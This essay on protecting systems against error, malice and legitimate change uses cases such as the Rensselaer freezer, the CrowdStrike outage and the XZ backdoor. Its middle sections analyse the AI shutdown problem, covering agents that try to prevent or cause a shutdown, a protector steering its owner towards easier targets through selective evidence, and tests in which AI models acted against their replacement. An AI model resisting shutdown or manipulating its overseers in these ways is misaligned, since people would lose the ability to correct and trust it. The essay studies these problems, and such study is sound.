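A freezer receives the same instruction from anyone who changes its set point from −80 °C to −20 °C. That person might be a technician who misread the display, a former employee with a working key card who wants to destroy the samples, or someone who wants to keep reagents at −20 °C now that the laboratory has moved the samples elsewhere.

A person who makes an *error* wants the same condition the protector maintains and would undo the change on learning its effect, so a clear warning is often enough. A display reading "Warm the chamber by 60 degrees?" would probably stop the technician, but it would only assure the saboteur that the change will have the intended effect. *Malice* calls for measures that work without the person's cooperation, such as restricted access or a second person's approval. With a *legitimate change of purpose*, the target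 condition itself has changed, and the protector should comply.

A response that suits mistakes can be wrong for sabotage. A freezer that asks users to confirm every change can catch errors, but a saboteur will just confirm. Refusing every change would block the saboteur, but the laboratory could not use its own freezer.

### The freezer at Rensselaer

In September 2020, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York, lost most of a freezer's contents, apparently through an error. Gulf News' *$1m suit filed for turning off power to US lab freezer* describes in detail the complaint the university filed in June 2023.

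Professor K.V. Lakshmi's laboratory studied photosynthesis, and its cell cultures and other specimens had to stay between about −82 °C and −78 °C. On 14 September the chamber holding them reached the upper limit and an alarm sounded. Lakshmi judged that the specimens would be safe if the temperature held, and called the manufacturer. Because of pandemic restrictions, nobody from the company could come until 21 September.

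In the meantime, a lock box around the power outlet prevented anyone from unplugging the freezer. A sign on the door said the freezer was awaiting repair, asked people not to move or unplug it, and explained how to silence the alarm.

On the evening of 17 September, a contract cleaner working in the laboratory heard the alarm. According to Fortune's *College files $1 million lawsuit* (2023), he tried to help by switching the circuit breakers on, but switched them off instead. Researchers found the freezer without power the next day, at −32 °C. The university says this destroyed more than 20 years of research. When university officials interviewed the cleaner, he said he had thought important breakers were off, and he still did not seem to believe he had done anything wrong.

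The university sued the cleaner's employer, Daigle Cleaning Systems, for at least $1 million. *University Janitor Destroys Over 20 Years of Scientific Research* (El-Yaouti, 2023) reports that the university accused the company of failing to train and supervise the cleaner. The company's contract for that semester was worth $1.427 million, according to *university sues company claims cleaner destroyed decades of research*, which adds that the specimens may already have been damaged before the power went off. These reports cover the filing but no verdict or settlement, so this account is the university's side of the dispute.

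If the account is right, the laboratory had protected only part of the freezer's power supply. The lock box secured the outlet but not the breaker panel that fed it, so the boundary, in terms of the locality argument, was incomplete. An inexpensive lock on the breaker would have closed that gap.

The alarm had also lost much of its value because it had been sounding for days, so nobody could tell from it that something new had gone wrong. Anyone responding would have had little time. Campus Safety Magazine's *Lawsuit* reports the university's claim that a change of three degrees could damage or destroy the specimens. At the warming rate estimated earlier, a freezer at −78 °C without power warms by a degree in about 17 minutes. The safest course would have been to move the specimens to a working freezer on the first day, if one had room.

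### A faulty update to 8.5 million machines

The cleaner's mistake affected one laboratory, but a software company can make the same kind of mistake on millions of machines at once, because its customers have given it standing permission to change them.

The American security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file meant to help Falcon recognise a new attack technique. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, hospitals and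 banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mismatch between the new file, which used 21 input fields, and the program that read it, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never needed the missing value. The new file did require it, and the program tried to read memory outside the list of values. The company's checking software missed the fault because it was written as if the program would supply 21 values.

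Many customers had sensibly set Falcon's main program to stay a version or two behind the latest, so that others would meet any new fault first. But that setting did not apply to the files describing attack techniques, which went to everyone at once. Like the laboratory's lock box, the precaution left another route open.

Recovery was slow because machines could not download a repair if they could not start. Technicians had to start many of them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, after first entering a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. It took about ten days to bring roughly 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon back online.

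CrowdStrike afterwards added checks on the number of inputs, began releasing these files in stages, and let customers control when they receive them. If the company had sent the July file to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, the same error would have disabled about 85,000 machines. In 2025 Microsoft began testing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where a similar fault would be less likely to crash the machine.

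### A backdoor from a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Tan became a co-maintainer and was publishing official releases by 2023.

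In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions of XZ containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ indirectly. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems without logging in. Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public source repository that other developers were most likely to read.

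Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test system took about half a second longer than they should, looked for the cause, and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but not their stable versions.

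The distributions returned to older releases, and Collin took back control, removed the malicious code and published a clean version in May. To narrow the route that the backdoor had used, the OpenSSH project, which writes the login program, added its own code for a small task. Some distributions had previously handled that task by loading a large library, which in turn loaded XZ. Two open-source foundations warned that unfamiliar people had made similar attempts to become maintainers of other projects.

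Tan had passed the most natural test of a maintainer by doing two years of good work. Training would not have helped, because Tan understood the software very well. Most users escaped because their distributions wait before adopting new releases and someone investigated a small anomaly during the wait.

### What organisations get wrong about insiders

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected cases of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Much of their advice is about assumptions that let organisations believe they are safe.

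A background check describes a person's past, so it can miss people who later change or come under pressure, and people who planned ahead to pass it. Managers nevertheless tend to trust checks to exclude anyone dangerous, and to think that serious insider problems happen elsewhere. Colleagues often see warning signs without acting on them. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, his supervisors had seen signs of his growing extremism, yet his formal evaluations remained favourable.

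Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on a single safeguard, assuming that staff follow the rules, and ruling out conspiracies. Two bodyguards acting together killed India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in 1984. Insiders know which alarms staff ignore and which doors they prop open, so the security an insider faces can differ greatly from the plan on paper.

Two of their other lessons apply to Rensselaer. Organisations concentrate on deliberate harm and overlook well-meaning mistakes, and they put so much effort into prevention that they neglect ways to limit the damage. If the laboratory had kept half its specimens in another building, it would have lost only the other half, whatever the cleaner intended.

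The guide's cases are mostly known failures, so they cannot show how often the same habits do no harm. A laboratory with weak supervision, for example, might go decades without sabotage. But the guide's remedies are mostly cheap, and many reduce mistakes as well as deliberate harm.

### Safeguards that leave the door open

*Least privilege* means giving each person only the access that their work requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it as a design principle for computer systems in 1975, but it applies equally to buildings, where a cleaner needs to reach the laboratory floor but not the breaker panel. The principle reduces the number of people who can cause a given kind of harm, by mistake or on purpose. It does not protect against people whose work requires the access, such as Tan after the promotion to co-maintainer.

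A *two-person rule* requires two people to approve or carry out an action. If a technician enters a wrong set point in one service visit out of 1,000, and a colleague who checks the setting catches nine in ten of these errors, the error rate falls to one in 10,000. The gain could be much larger against sabotage. If one employee in 1,000 would destroy the samples, and managers choose pairs at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two saboteurs. But if the second person signs without checking, the error rate stays at one in 1,000, and a single saboteur can destroy the samples. A saboteur who can choose or recruit a partner also defeats the rule.

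An *interlock* makes a dangerous action impossible until some condition holds. A freezer could reject any set point above −60 °C while its records show samples inside, or a lock could hold the breaker in the "on" position. Interlocks work best against errors that the designer foresaw, and they work even when the person is tired or has not read the sign. But people sometimes need to cut the power quickly, for example in an electrical fire, so an interlock usually needs an override, which a saboteur may know how to use.

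*Staged updates* send a change to a few machines first and continue only if those machines keep working. This works well for errors that appear quickly, as the CrowdStrike fault did. A backdoor that stays inactive until its owner uses it would pass an hour's trial on 1% of machines and might pass a year's trial on all of them. When the update is itself a defence, staging also leaves the machines still waiting for it open to the attack it was meant to stop.

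*Reversible actions* limit the harm from any change that someone notices in time. A computer can keep the previous version of its software and return to it if the new one fails to start. A freezer's owner cannot undo a thaw, but can delay changes to the temperature setting. The freezer might message two members of staff when someone enters a new set point, then apply it 24 hours later. This gives people a day to catch an error or sabotage, and an owner who wants to use the freezer differently only has to wait.

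| Safeguard | Against error | Against malice | When the owner's purpose changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Fewer people can make the mistake | Useless against those who need the access | Someone with authority has to make the change |
| Two-person rule | Works if the second person checks | Works unless the two collude | Needs two people who agree |
| Interlock | Strong if the designer foresaw the error | Weak against someone who knows the override | Needs the override |
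| Staged updates | Strong if the fault appears quickly | Weak against a hidden backdoor | The change arrives gradually |
| Reversible actions | Strong if someone notices in time | Limits damage unless the saboteur can also block the reversal | The owner waits, and can change back |

These measures are all local, so none of them requires control over the cleaner's employer, CrowdStrike's offices or whoever was behind the name Jia Tan. A laboratory can also use source control by improving the contractor's training, as the university's lawyer stressed. Training would help with well-meaning cleaners, but a lock on the breaker would work for untrained ones too.

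### A protector that resists correction

Each safeguard makes the protector harder to change. If a designer went further and built a protector that reversed every change to its target, it would handle the misread display and the resentful former employee, but it would also reverse the owner's changes.

Suppose a freezer's thermometer has drifted and reads 10 degrees too cold, so the display shows −80 °C when the chamber is at −70 °C. A technician with a better thermometer compensates by changing the set point to −90 °C. A freezer that reverses every departure from a set point of −80 °C will reverse this correction too, because its own readings matched −80 °C until the technician made the change. Making the freezer more reliable at resisting mistakes therefore also makes it more likely to preserve its own.

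Switching off the breaker at Rensselaer disabled a freezer, much as cutting the wires would disable Flint's robot. Changing the freezer's set point would instead have left it working towards the wrong target. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change is enough to redirect it towards a different target. The robot is highly retargetable. A tree is much less so, because changing the shape of the leaves it grows would require altering the genetic code in all its cells at once. A tree can even regrow after someone cuts it down at the base.

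A protector that resembled a tree would survive almost any careless or hostile insider, but its owner could not redirect it. Flint points out that people can steer a system if they can find changes that bring its target into line with their own goals. A maintainer therefore needs the same opening that a saboteur would use.

For an ordinary freezer, the laboratory can solve the problem by locking the control panel and deciding who may open it, because the thermostat cannot interfere with that decision. The problem becomes much harder when the protector can plan, because it may be able to affect who reaches the panel and what they do there.

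### The suspend button

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied this problem using the example of a button that shuts down a capable AI system. They wanted the people in charge to be able to press the button at any time. They also wanted the system to have a reason to keep the button working, but no reason to influence whether anyone presses it.

These aims are difficult to combine. Suppose an AI system looks after 100 samples and values an outcome by the number it expects to save. If it keeps running, it expects to save 90. If its designers assign shutdown a value of 0, the system gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If they assign shutdown a value of 100, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. A value of 90 makes it indifferent, but only until circumstances change. If a compressor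 breaks and the system now expects to save 70, shutdown becomes the better option.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that changes with circumstances, so that pressing the button never leaves the system better or worse off by its own measure. In the example, the value of shutdown would fall to 70 along with the value of running. The system would then have no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to maintain it. Soares and colleagues found that such a system would act as if nobody would ever press the button. It might accept a software update that deleted the button's code as useless, or build another program that ignored the button.

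*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that show how widely the difficulty applies. The theorems concern agents that know people could shut them down and that can interfere with shutdown. They do not apply to a thermostat or to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which, as Thornley notes, does not know about shutdown and cannot prevent it.

The First Theorem covers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 10% if the agent leaves the button alone, 1% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. An agent that prefers to stay on gets its preferred outcome 99% of the time if it tries to prevent a press, compared with 90% if it leaves the button alone. According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference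 will try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and does not mind the act of interfering itself.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that collects between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. The agent's preferences are assumed to be consistent and to rank every pair of options. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one, because it prefers four facts to three in a short run. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings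 of a short run with a long one, and in the rest it has a preference about whether shutdown comes early or late.

An agent may have to give up a lot to interfere, which could discourage it. According to the Third Theorem, patience weakens this deterrent. Suppose an agent would give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step, as a useful agent probably should. If it gains nothing from a step in which it finds no facts, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more. The patience a protector needs to plan maintenance years ahead therefore also makes it willing to give up more to interfere.

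Developers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button might still hide its behaviour, offer a misleading argument, make a threat or build a decoy button. Training against each method separately may produce specific aversions that don't cover every method. The aversion may also be too weak to stop the agent when it has an unusually good opportunity to interfere. In tests reported in 2025 and 2026, some AI models acted against their own replacement or shutdown, but researchers disagree about how far ambiguous instructions explain this.

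These theorems assume certain conditions, so designers can look for an agent that violates one of them. Thornley is exploring agents whose preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. An agent that is indifferent between two options will choose whichever one becomes slightly better, whereas an agent that leaves them unranked may still have no preference after a small improvement. If it leaves early and late shutdown unranked, saving one more sample need not give it a reason to delay the press. But the agent would also need a rule for choosing between unranked options, and only some rules would keep it away from the button. Critics of the whole approach question whether capable agents will resemble the theorems' ideal reasoners closely enough for the results to apply, since people and existing AI models often do not.

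### Whatever the owner last authorised

Another proposal is to build correction into the target, so that the protector aims for whatever condition its owner most recently authorised instead of a fixed −80 °C. When the laboratory changes the set point to −20 °C, the target becomes −20 °C, and a faithful protector has no reason to resist the change. Thornley mentions a related concern, that developers might succeed only in giving agents goals that match the particular things people want today, and those wants may change. A target defined by the owner's latest decision would change with them.

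This handles a legitimate change of purpose well, but it does not prevent error or malice. An owner could authorise the wrong value by typing −20 instead of −80, and Tan had the authority to publish the backdoored XZ releases. The protector would still need to apply some of the earlier safeguards, such as a delay and a second signature, to the authorisation itself.

A planning protector also raises a more serious objection. If success means meeting whatever target the owner has authorised, the protector can succeed more often by getting the owner to authorise an easier one. Suppose it can keep the chamber within 3 degrees of −80 °C on 95% of nights, and within 20 degrees on 99.9%. If it tries to persuade the owner to accept the wider tolerance, with an even chance of succeeding, its expected success rate rises from 95% to about 97.5%, but the samples are no better protected. It need not lie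 to do this, because it could mention only the studies in which samples survived warming. This is the same problem as the button, with the owner's decision in place of the button press.

Designers could make the protector judge future nights by the target in force when it makes its plan. It would then gain nothing by getting the tolerance widened tomorrow. But if the owner switched to −20 °C tomorrow, the protector would count every later night as a failure by today's standard, so it would have a reason to prevent the switch. Designers could also limit its plans to the period before the owner's next decision. That would weaken its incentives both to seek a wider tolerance and to prevent a switch, but a protector that plans only as far as tomorrow morning will not order a compressor part that takes a week to arrive.

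Until someone finds a better design, much of the work has to happen outside the protector. The laboratory can let an AI system run the compressors and order parts, while people it cannot contact set the target and control the power switch. The drawback is that the system may be the first to have evidence that the target is unrealistic or the thermometer has drifted. Organisations face a milder version of this problem with human managers, who know most about what is achievable but also benefit from easier goals. They usually let the manager report the evidence and have someone else check it before anyone changes the goal.

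## How a longer time horizon widens what must be guarded

A laboratory that needs its freezer to stay cold until tomorrow morning can ignore almost everything outside the city. If the freezer has to stay cold for a century, the laboratory also has to consider floods, wars and bankruptcies. The *causal neighbourhood* of a region for a time horizon *T* is the set of all sources whose effects can reach the region within *T*. Lengthening *T* can only add sources to this set, but a protector may not need to control the added ones. Some may have hardly any effect on the region, and for those that do matter, absorbing the effects may be easier than controlling the source.

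### How far a cause can travel

Nothing travels faster than light, so the neighbourhood cannot extend further than *cT*, where *c* is about 300,000 km per second and *T* is the time horizon. Light could travel halfway round the Earth in 0.07 seconds, so in practice this limit excludes nothing on the planet. For a one-year goal, the limit includes all the Sun's planets but not the nearest other star, which is about 4.2 light years away, and for a century-long goal it includes thousands of stars.

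The limit applies only to events that happen after the period begins. Effects already on their way, such as radiation from a star that exploded thousands of years ago, can come from farther away. No protector can act on the source of that radiation, because the explosion is over.

Most disturbances travel much more slowly than light. These are rough speeds:

| What moves | Speed | Time to reach the far side of the world |
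|---|---|---|
| Storm | 40 km/h | Three weeks, if it lasted that long |
| Container ship | 35 km/h | Three to four weeks |
| Airliner | 900 km/h | Under a day of flying |
| Signal in optical fibre | 200,000 km/s | A tenth of a second |

Within about a month, people, goods and signals from almost anywhere on Earth can reach the freezer. Most storms can't travel that far because they die out within a week or two. Planning for a century instead of a month therefore adds few new places from which a threat could come. It mainly adds slow processes, such as a rising sea, and events too rare to expect in any particular month.

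A threat can affect the target from farther away than a protector can act to stop it at its source. The protector's message has to travel out before the changed effect can travel back, so even at the speed of light, the protector can only influence sources within half of *cT*. A laboratory can phone a port weeks before a ship arrives, but a malicious command reaches the freezer's control panel before anyone can respond at the command's origin.

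### Influence that fades with distance

Suppose, for illustration, that sources lie evenly across a flat plane, with ρ of them per square kilometre, and that the influence of each falls with its distance *r* as e^(−*r*/ℓ). The length ℓ is the distance over which influence drops to 37% of its starting value. A thin ring at distance *r* has an area of 2π*r* d*r*, so the total influence from everything within a distance *R* is

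2πρ ∫ *r* e^(−*r*/ℓ) d*r* = 2πρℓ² [1 − (1 + *R*/ℓ) e^(−*R*/ℓ)],

with the integral running from 0 to *R*. The bracket gives the share of the total that comes from within *R*. It is 59% at 2ℓ, 96% at 5ℓ and 99.95% at 10ℓ. If ℓ is 10 km, a protector who deals with everything within 50 km has dealt with about 96% of the influence, however long *T* is.

The result changes if influence fades only with the square of distance. The total from beyond the first kilometre is then proportional to ln *R*, with *R* in kilometres, so it keeps growing as the neighbourhood widens, and each tenfold increase in distance adds the same amount. Sources between 1,000 and 10,000 km away together contribute as much as those between 1 and 10 km away. Slightly faster fading is enough to make the total level off. If influence falls with the cube of distance, 90% of the total from beyond the first kilometre comes from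 within 10 km.

For example, the total starlight reaching Earth depends on how long light has had to travel. Each star's light fades with the square of its distance, but if stars were evenly spread, the number in each equally thick shell around Earth would grow with the square of distance, so every shell would contribute the same amount of light. The night sky is dark largely because the universe is not old enough for light from more distant shells to have arrived.

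The slow growth under the inverse-square rule also depends on all the sources pushing the same way. If their pushes are random and independent, they partly cancel, and their variances add instead. Each variance falls with the fourth power of distance, so sources between 1 and 10 km away contribute 99% of the total variance from beyond the first kilometre.

Some threats do not weaken with distance. A hacker 10,000 km away can do as much damage through a network connection as one across the street. The total threat from hackers therefore grows with the area of the neighbourhood around the target, until that neighbourhood covers the whole world. The protector can still deal with all of them at one place, by securing or removing the connection.

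### Rare events

A longer horizon also gives rare events more time to happen. If harmful events arrive independently at a constant combined rate λ, the chance of at least one within a horizon *T* is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). To keep that chance below 1%, λ*T* must stay below about 0.01.

| Horizon | Highest combined hazard rate | Sources that begin to matter for the freezer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | One per 100 years | Long power cuts, compressor faults, mistakes by staff and contractors, burglars |
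| 100 years | One per 10,000 years | Fires, severe floods, war, loss of funding, the end of spare parts |
| 10,000 years | One per million years | Collapse of the state, giant eruptions, asteroids |

The limit applies to all the sources together, so if ten are equally dangerous, each gets a tenth of it. Suppose fire destroys the building once in 2,000 years on average. Over one year, the risk of fire is 5% of the limit, and the laboratory might reasonably worry about other things first. Over a century, it is five times the limit. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once in half a million years, so the risk of an impact is 2% of the limit over a century and twice the limit over 10,000 years.

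How hard it is to meet these limits depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the site in the earlier buffer calculation has two power cuts a year, and running out of stored electricity is the only danger. If the lengths of cuts follow the exponential distribution, the site needs 10.6 hours of storage for a one-year goal, 19.8 hours for a century and 29 hours for 10,000 years. Under the power law with exponent 1, the same goals require 100 hours, 10,000 hours (about 14 months) and a million hours (about 114 years). A longer horizon is therefore a strong reason to look beyond the site only if the lengths of cuts follow the power law.

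Records are also too short to confirm such low rates. If no losses occur in *n* years of operation, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence only that the annual rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a type of freezer meets the century limit would take 30,000 freezer-years without a loss. The Danish records described earlier cover 53 freezers for up to ten years each, or at most 530 freezer-years. Even without a loss, they would only have shown a rate below about one loss per 177 freezer-years.

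### At a time, throughout and for ever

"Keep the chamber at −80 °C for ten years" can mean that the chamber must be cold on a date ten years away, or that it must stay cold every day until then. Suppose a freezer breaks down once a year on average and takes three days to repair. If the laboratory keeps repairing it, the chance that it is out of order on a given date is about 0.8%, whether that date is next year or next century. But the chance that it runs for ten years without a breakdown is about one in 22,000.

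Being cold *at* time *T* therefore requires protection mainly against sources that act in the last few days and against anything that would permanently end the repairs, whereas staying cold *throughout* *T* requires protection against everything in the table. The two goals are the same for the samples, because a thawed sample does not recover.

A goal that must hold *for ever* depends on how the hazard rate changes. If the rate at time *t* is λ(*t*), the chance of never failing is

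exp(−∫ λ(*t*) d*t*),

with the integral running from now to infinity. With any constant rate above zero, the integral is infinite and failure is certain. A rate of one per billion years gives a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years, but no chance of lasting for ever.

If the rate falls fast enough, its integral is finite. Suppose the rate starts at one per 10,000 years and halves every century. The integral is then about 0.0144, so the chance of never failing is 98.6%. A rate proportional to 1/*t* falls too slowly. If the rate is 0.01/(1 + *t*) per year, failure is eventually certain, although the chance of having failed does not reach 50% for about 10³⁰ years.

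A group of freezers may appear to have a falling failure rate even when no individual freezer does. Suppose half of them fail at a rate of 0.1 a year and half at 0.001. After 50 years, the group's failure rate falls from about one in 20 a year to one in 590 a year, because nearly all the less reliable freezers have failed. Each remaining freezer still has the same constant failure rate and will eventually fail.

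A protector could make the failure rate fall by adding copies in new places faster than it loses them, or by learning how to prevent each kind of failure. But copies on one planet share some hazards, and the rate cannot fall below the chance of those. In about a billion years, for example, the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth's surface too hot for life. Flint's *The ground of optimization* describes a system as dying when it crosses the rim of its basin of attraction. Every basin has a rim, so a system with the same small chance of crossing it each century will eventually die, as it would under random noise.

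Whoever sets the goal can avoid much of this by giving it an end date. Some targets also become less dangerous to neglect over time. After hundreds of thousands of years of decay, for example, spent nuclear fuel is about as radioactive as the ore it came from.

### Nuclear waste without guards

American rules on nuclear waste suggest that a longer horizon does not call for more source control, since the people who bury this waste would otherwise be expected to rely on it most. The rules cover *active institutional controls*, which include controlling access to the site by guards or similar means, maintaining the site and cleaning up leaks, according to the text reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. The Environmental Protection Agency (2013), or EPA, wants these controls to continue for as long as practicable after disposal, but an assessment of how well the site will contain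 the waste may not count on them for more than 100 years.

The government still intends to look after the sites, and EPA guidance reproduced by CustomsMobile commits it to keeping ownership of them. But the safety calculation cannot rely on anyone being there.

One reason for the caution is that organisations may not last. If an organisation guarding a site ceases to function once in 500 years on average, it has an 82% chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 485 million of lasting 10,000 years. Controlling distant sources instead of guarding the site would not help, because that work also stops when the organisation does. A longer horizon therefore adds sources to control and makes it less likely that anyone will still be there to control them. A thick layer of rock, by contrast, can protect the site without staff or electricity.

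The original 1985 rule, as printed in the Federal Register, limited radiation doses to individuals and contamination of groundwater for 1,000 years. After a court sent the rule back, EPA lengthened both periods to 10,000 years in 1993. The current groundwater standard, as worded by J. J. Keller, requires a "reasonable expectation" that undisturbed waste will meet the limits, not complete assurance.

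The rule also limits the total release over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding a set quantity must be below one in ten, and the chance of exceeding ten times that quantity must be below one in 1,000. If the hazard rate is constant, these limits are equivalent to about one event per 95,000 years and one per 10 million years. Assessors may ignore any kind of event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening during the period, or about once in 100 million years. This cut-off keeps the list of threats finite even though the causal neighbourhood is enormous.

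EPA wrote a separate rule, 40 CFR 197, for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned site for America's spent nuclear fuel until the government stopped work on the project around 2010. The rule originally covered 10,000 years, but in 2004 a federal court rejected that limit because scientific advisers had recommended covering the time of greatest risk, which could come much later. In 2008 EPA extended the standard to a million years, partly by allowing a higher dose in the later period. It kept the limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and set a limit of 1 millisievert a year after that, roughly a third of the dose an average American gets from natural sources.

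### Onkalo

Finland has come closest to permanently burying spent nuclear fuel. On 22 October 2026 the government granted an operating licence for the Onkalo repository on the island of Olkiluoto, as the waste company Posiva announced in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). The licence is the first of its kind in the world and came 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

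Posiva cannot start operating its used fuel repository until the nuclear regulator, STUK, inspects the facility, and the company has not given a starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva expects to keep placing canisters until the 2120s, then fill the tunnels and close the site. Responsibility for the fuel will then pass to the state.

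The canisters in Finland's spent nuclear fuel repository are made of iron and copper and will lie 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Clay around each canister will slow the movement of water. *Historisk vedtak* (Hole, 2026) gives the intended storage time as 100,000 years. A 1% chance of failure over that period would allow an average of one failure per 10 million years.

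Over such a long horizon, the designers must also plan for ice ages. An ice sheet a couple of kilometres thick may cover the island again, and earthquakes may follow when it melts. The designers can't prevent an ice age, so they chose a depth where conditions change much less than at the surface, and canisters strong enough to bear the extra pressure.

The alternative is to leave the fuel in interim storage at the power stations. This works for decades, but the pools need water, maintenance and guards for as long as they hold fuel. Posiva's repository also depends on people for the century or so before closure. The company's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, called a stable society a prerequisite for the licence.

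Nobody may be there to correct a mistake in a passive barrier. The canisters all use much the same design, so an error about how copper behaves could affect every one. Some Swedish researchers have argued that copper corrodes faster in oxygen-free water than the designers assumed. Other scientists dispute this, and in 2022 Sweden approved a repository that uses a similar canister. Even if copper does corrode faster, clay and bedrock would still slow a leak.

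### People who dig later

Future people are the hardest threat to exclude. Someone who drills for minerals in 3,000 years may not know that the waste is there, or may find a warning and be unable to read it. *Passive institutional controls*, such as markers and archives, can make this less likely. EPA's criteria for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for military waste in New Mexico, allow assessors to count on these controls for no more than several hundred years. J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls* reproduces the text, under which assessors may not assume that markers and records will rule out intrusion entirely.

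For sites away from sedimentary rock, EPA guidance caps the accidental drilling that assessors have to assume at three boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. At that rate, a repository covering one square kilometre has a 95% chance of being hit at least once in that period. A goal of preventing every hit would be hopeless, because keeping the chance of failure to 1% over the same period would allow only one borehole per million years.

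The rule avoids this by limiting how much radioactive material escapes. A driller who went through one of 3,300 canisters at a site like Onkalo would directly open about 0.03% of them. Regulators can also ask for sites without valuable minerals, though the New Mexico plant lies in a region with oil, gas and potash.

Deliberate digging is a more serious objection. Each of Onkalo's canisters contains several tonnes of copper, and the fuel contains plutonium. Much of the intense radiation that would deter a thief fades within a few centuries, but most of the plutonium lasts for thousands of years. A marker meant to warn unsuspecting drillers might also attract treasure hunters. Regulators generally leave deliberate intrusion out of their calculations because they hold people who dig knowingly responsible for the consequences, which may be a fair way to assign blame but doesn't protect anyone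 living nearby.

But this objection gives little support to source control, because the people who might dig have not been born and nobody today can police them. The designers can only make the waste hard to reach and limit the harm if somebody reaches it.

### The seed vault on Svalbard

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic, combines passive barriers with continuing human care. It holds duplicates of seeds from other collections, called *genebanks*. By 2026 it had more than 1.4 million samples from 134 institutions, according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, a page by Crop Trust, which helps run the vault.

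Refrigeration keeps the seeds at −18 °C. If it stopped, the permafrost would still keep them frozen, but only at a few degrees below zero. A Norwegian state agency monitors the building continuously, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation*. The genebanks that deposit the seeds remain responsible for testing whether they still germinate and for growing replacements.

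In October 2016, heavy rain sent water into the Seed Vault's access tunnel, but the seeds, much deeper in the mountain, were unharmed. The vault's partners explained in Crop Trust's *Press statement on the Seed Vault* (2017) that the permafrost around the tunnel had not formed as planned. For a while, the vault relied on pumps that ran around the clock (Government.no, May 2017), so a barrier that the designers had expected to be passive needed electricity and staff.

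The vault's coordinator, Åsmund Asdal, said in Sierra Club's *Is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault Truly Impregnable?* that nobody had meant to make it "climate change-proof", because people knew much less about the climate when they planned it. The permafrost fell short of the plan within nine years, which is a warning for anyone who relies on passive barriers for centuries.

The repairs were local. Workers dug drainage ditches, built waterproof walls and removed equipment that was heating the tunnel. Removing the equipment was source control, but the source was only a few metres away. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Towards a watertight access tunnel* describes the next stage, due for completion in 2019, which was to add a watertight concrete tunnel and a separate building for the machinery. Slowing global warming would help the permafrost over the coming century, but the vault's managers could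 not do that, and it could not have kept the tunnel dry in 2017.

The vault had already proved its value by then. ICARDA, an agricultural research centre that kept its main genebank near Aleppo, sent 116,476 samples to Svalbard between 2008 and 2014, about 80% of its Syrian collection. After war forced its staff out, ICARDA withdrew 38,071 samples in 2015, 54,356 in 2017 and the remaining 24,049 in 2019, and used them to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. The seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. By October 2019, ICARDA had sent 71,229 samples back to the vault.

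ICARDA could not stop the Syrian war, but it protected its seeds by keeping duplicates where the war could not reach them. Suppose that each of two sites loses its collection once a century, independently, and that replacing a lost collection takes four years. Both sites would then be empty at the same time about once in 1,250 years. With a third site, all three would be empty together about once in 21,000 years, which is rare enough for the century goal in the table. The calculation fails if one event can reach every site, or if nobody pays to replace the lost seeds.

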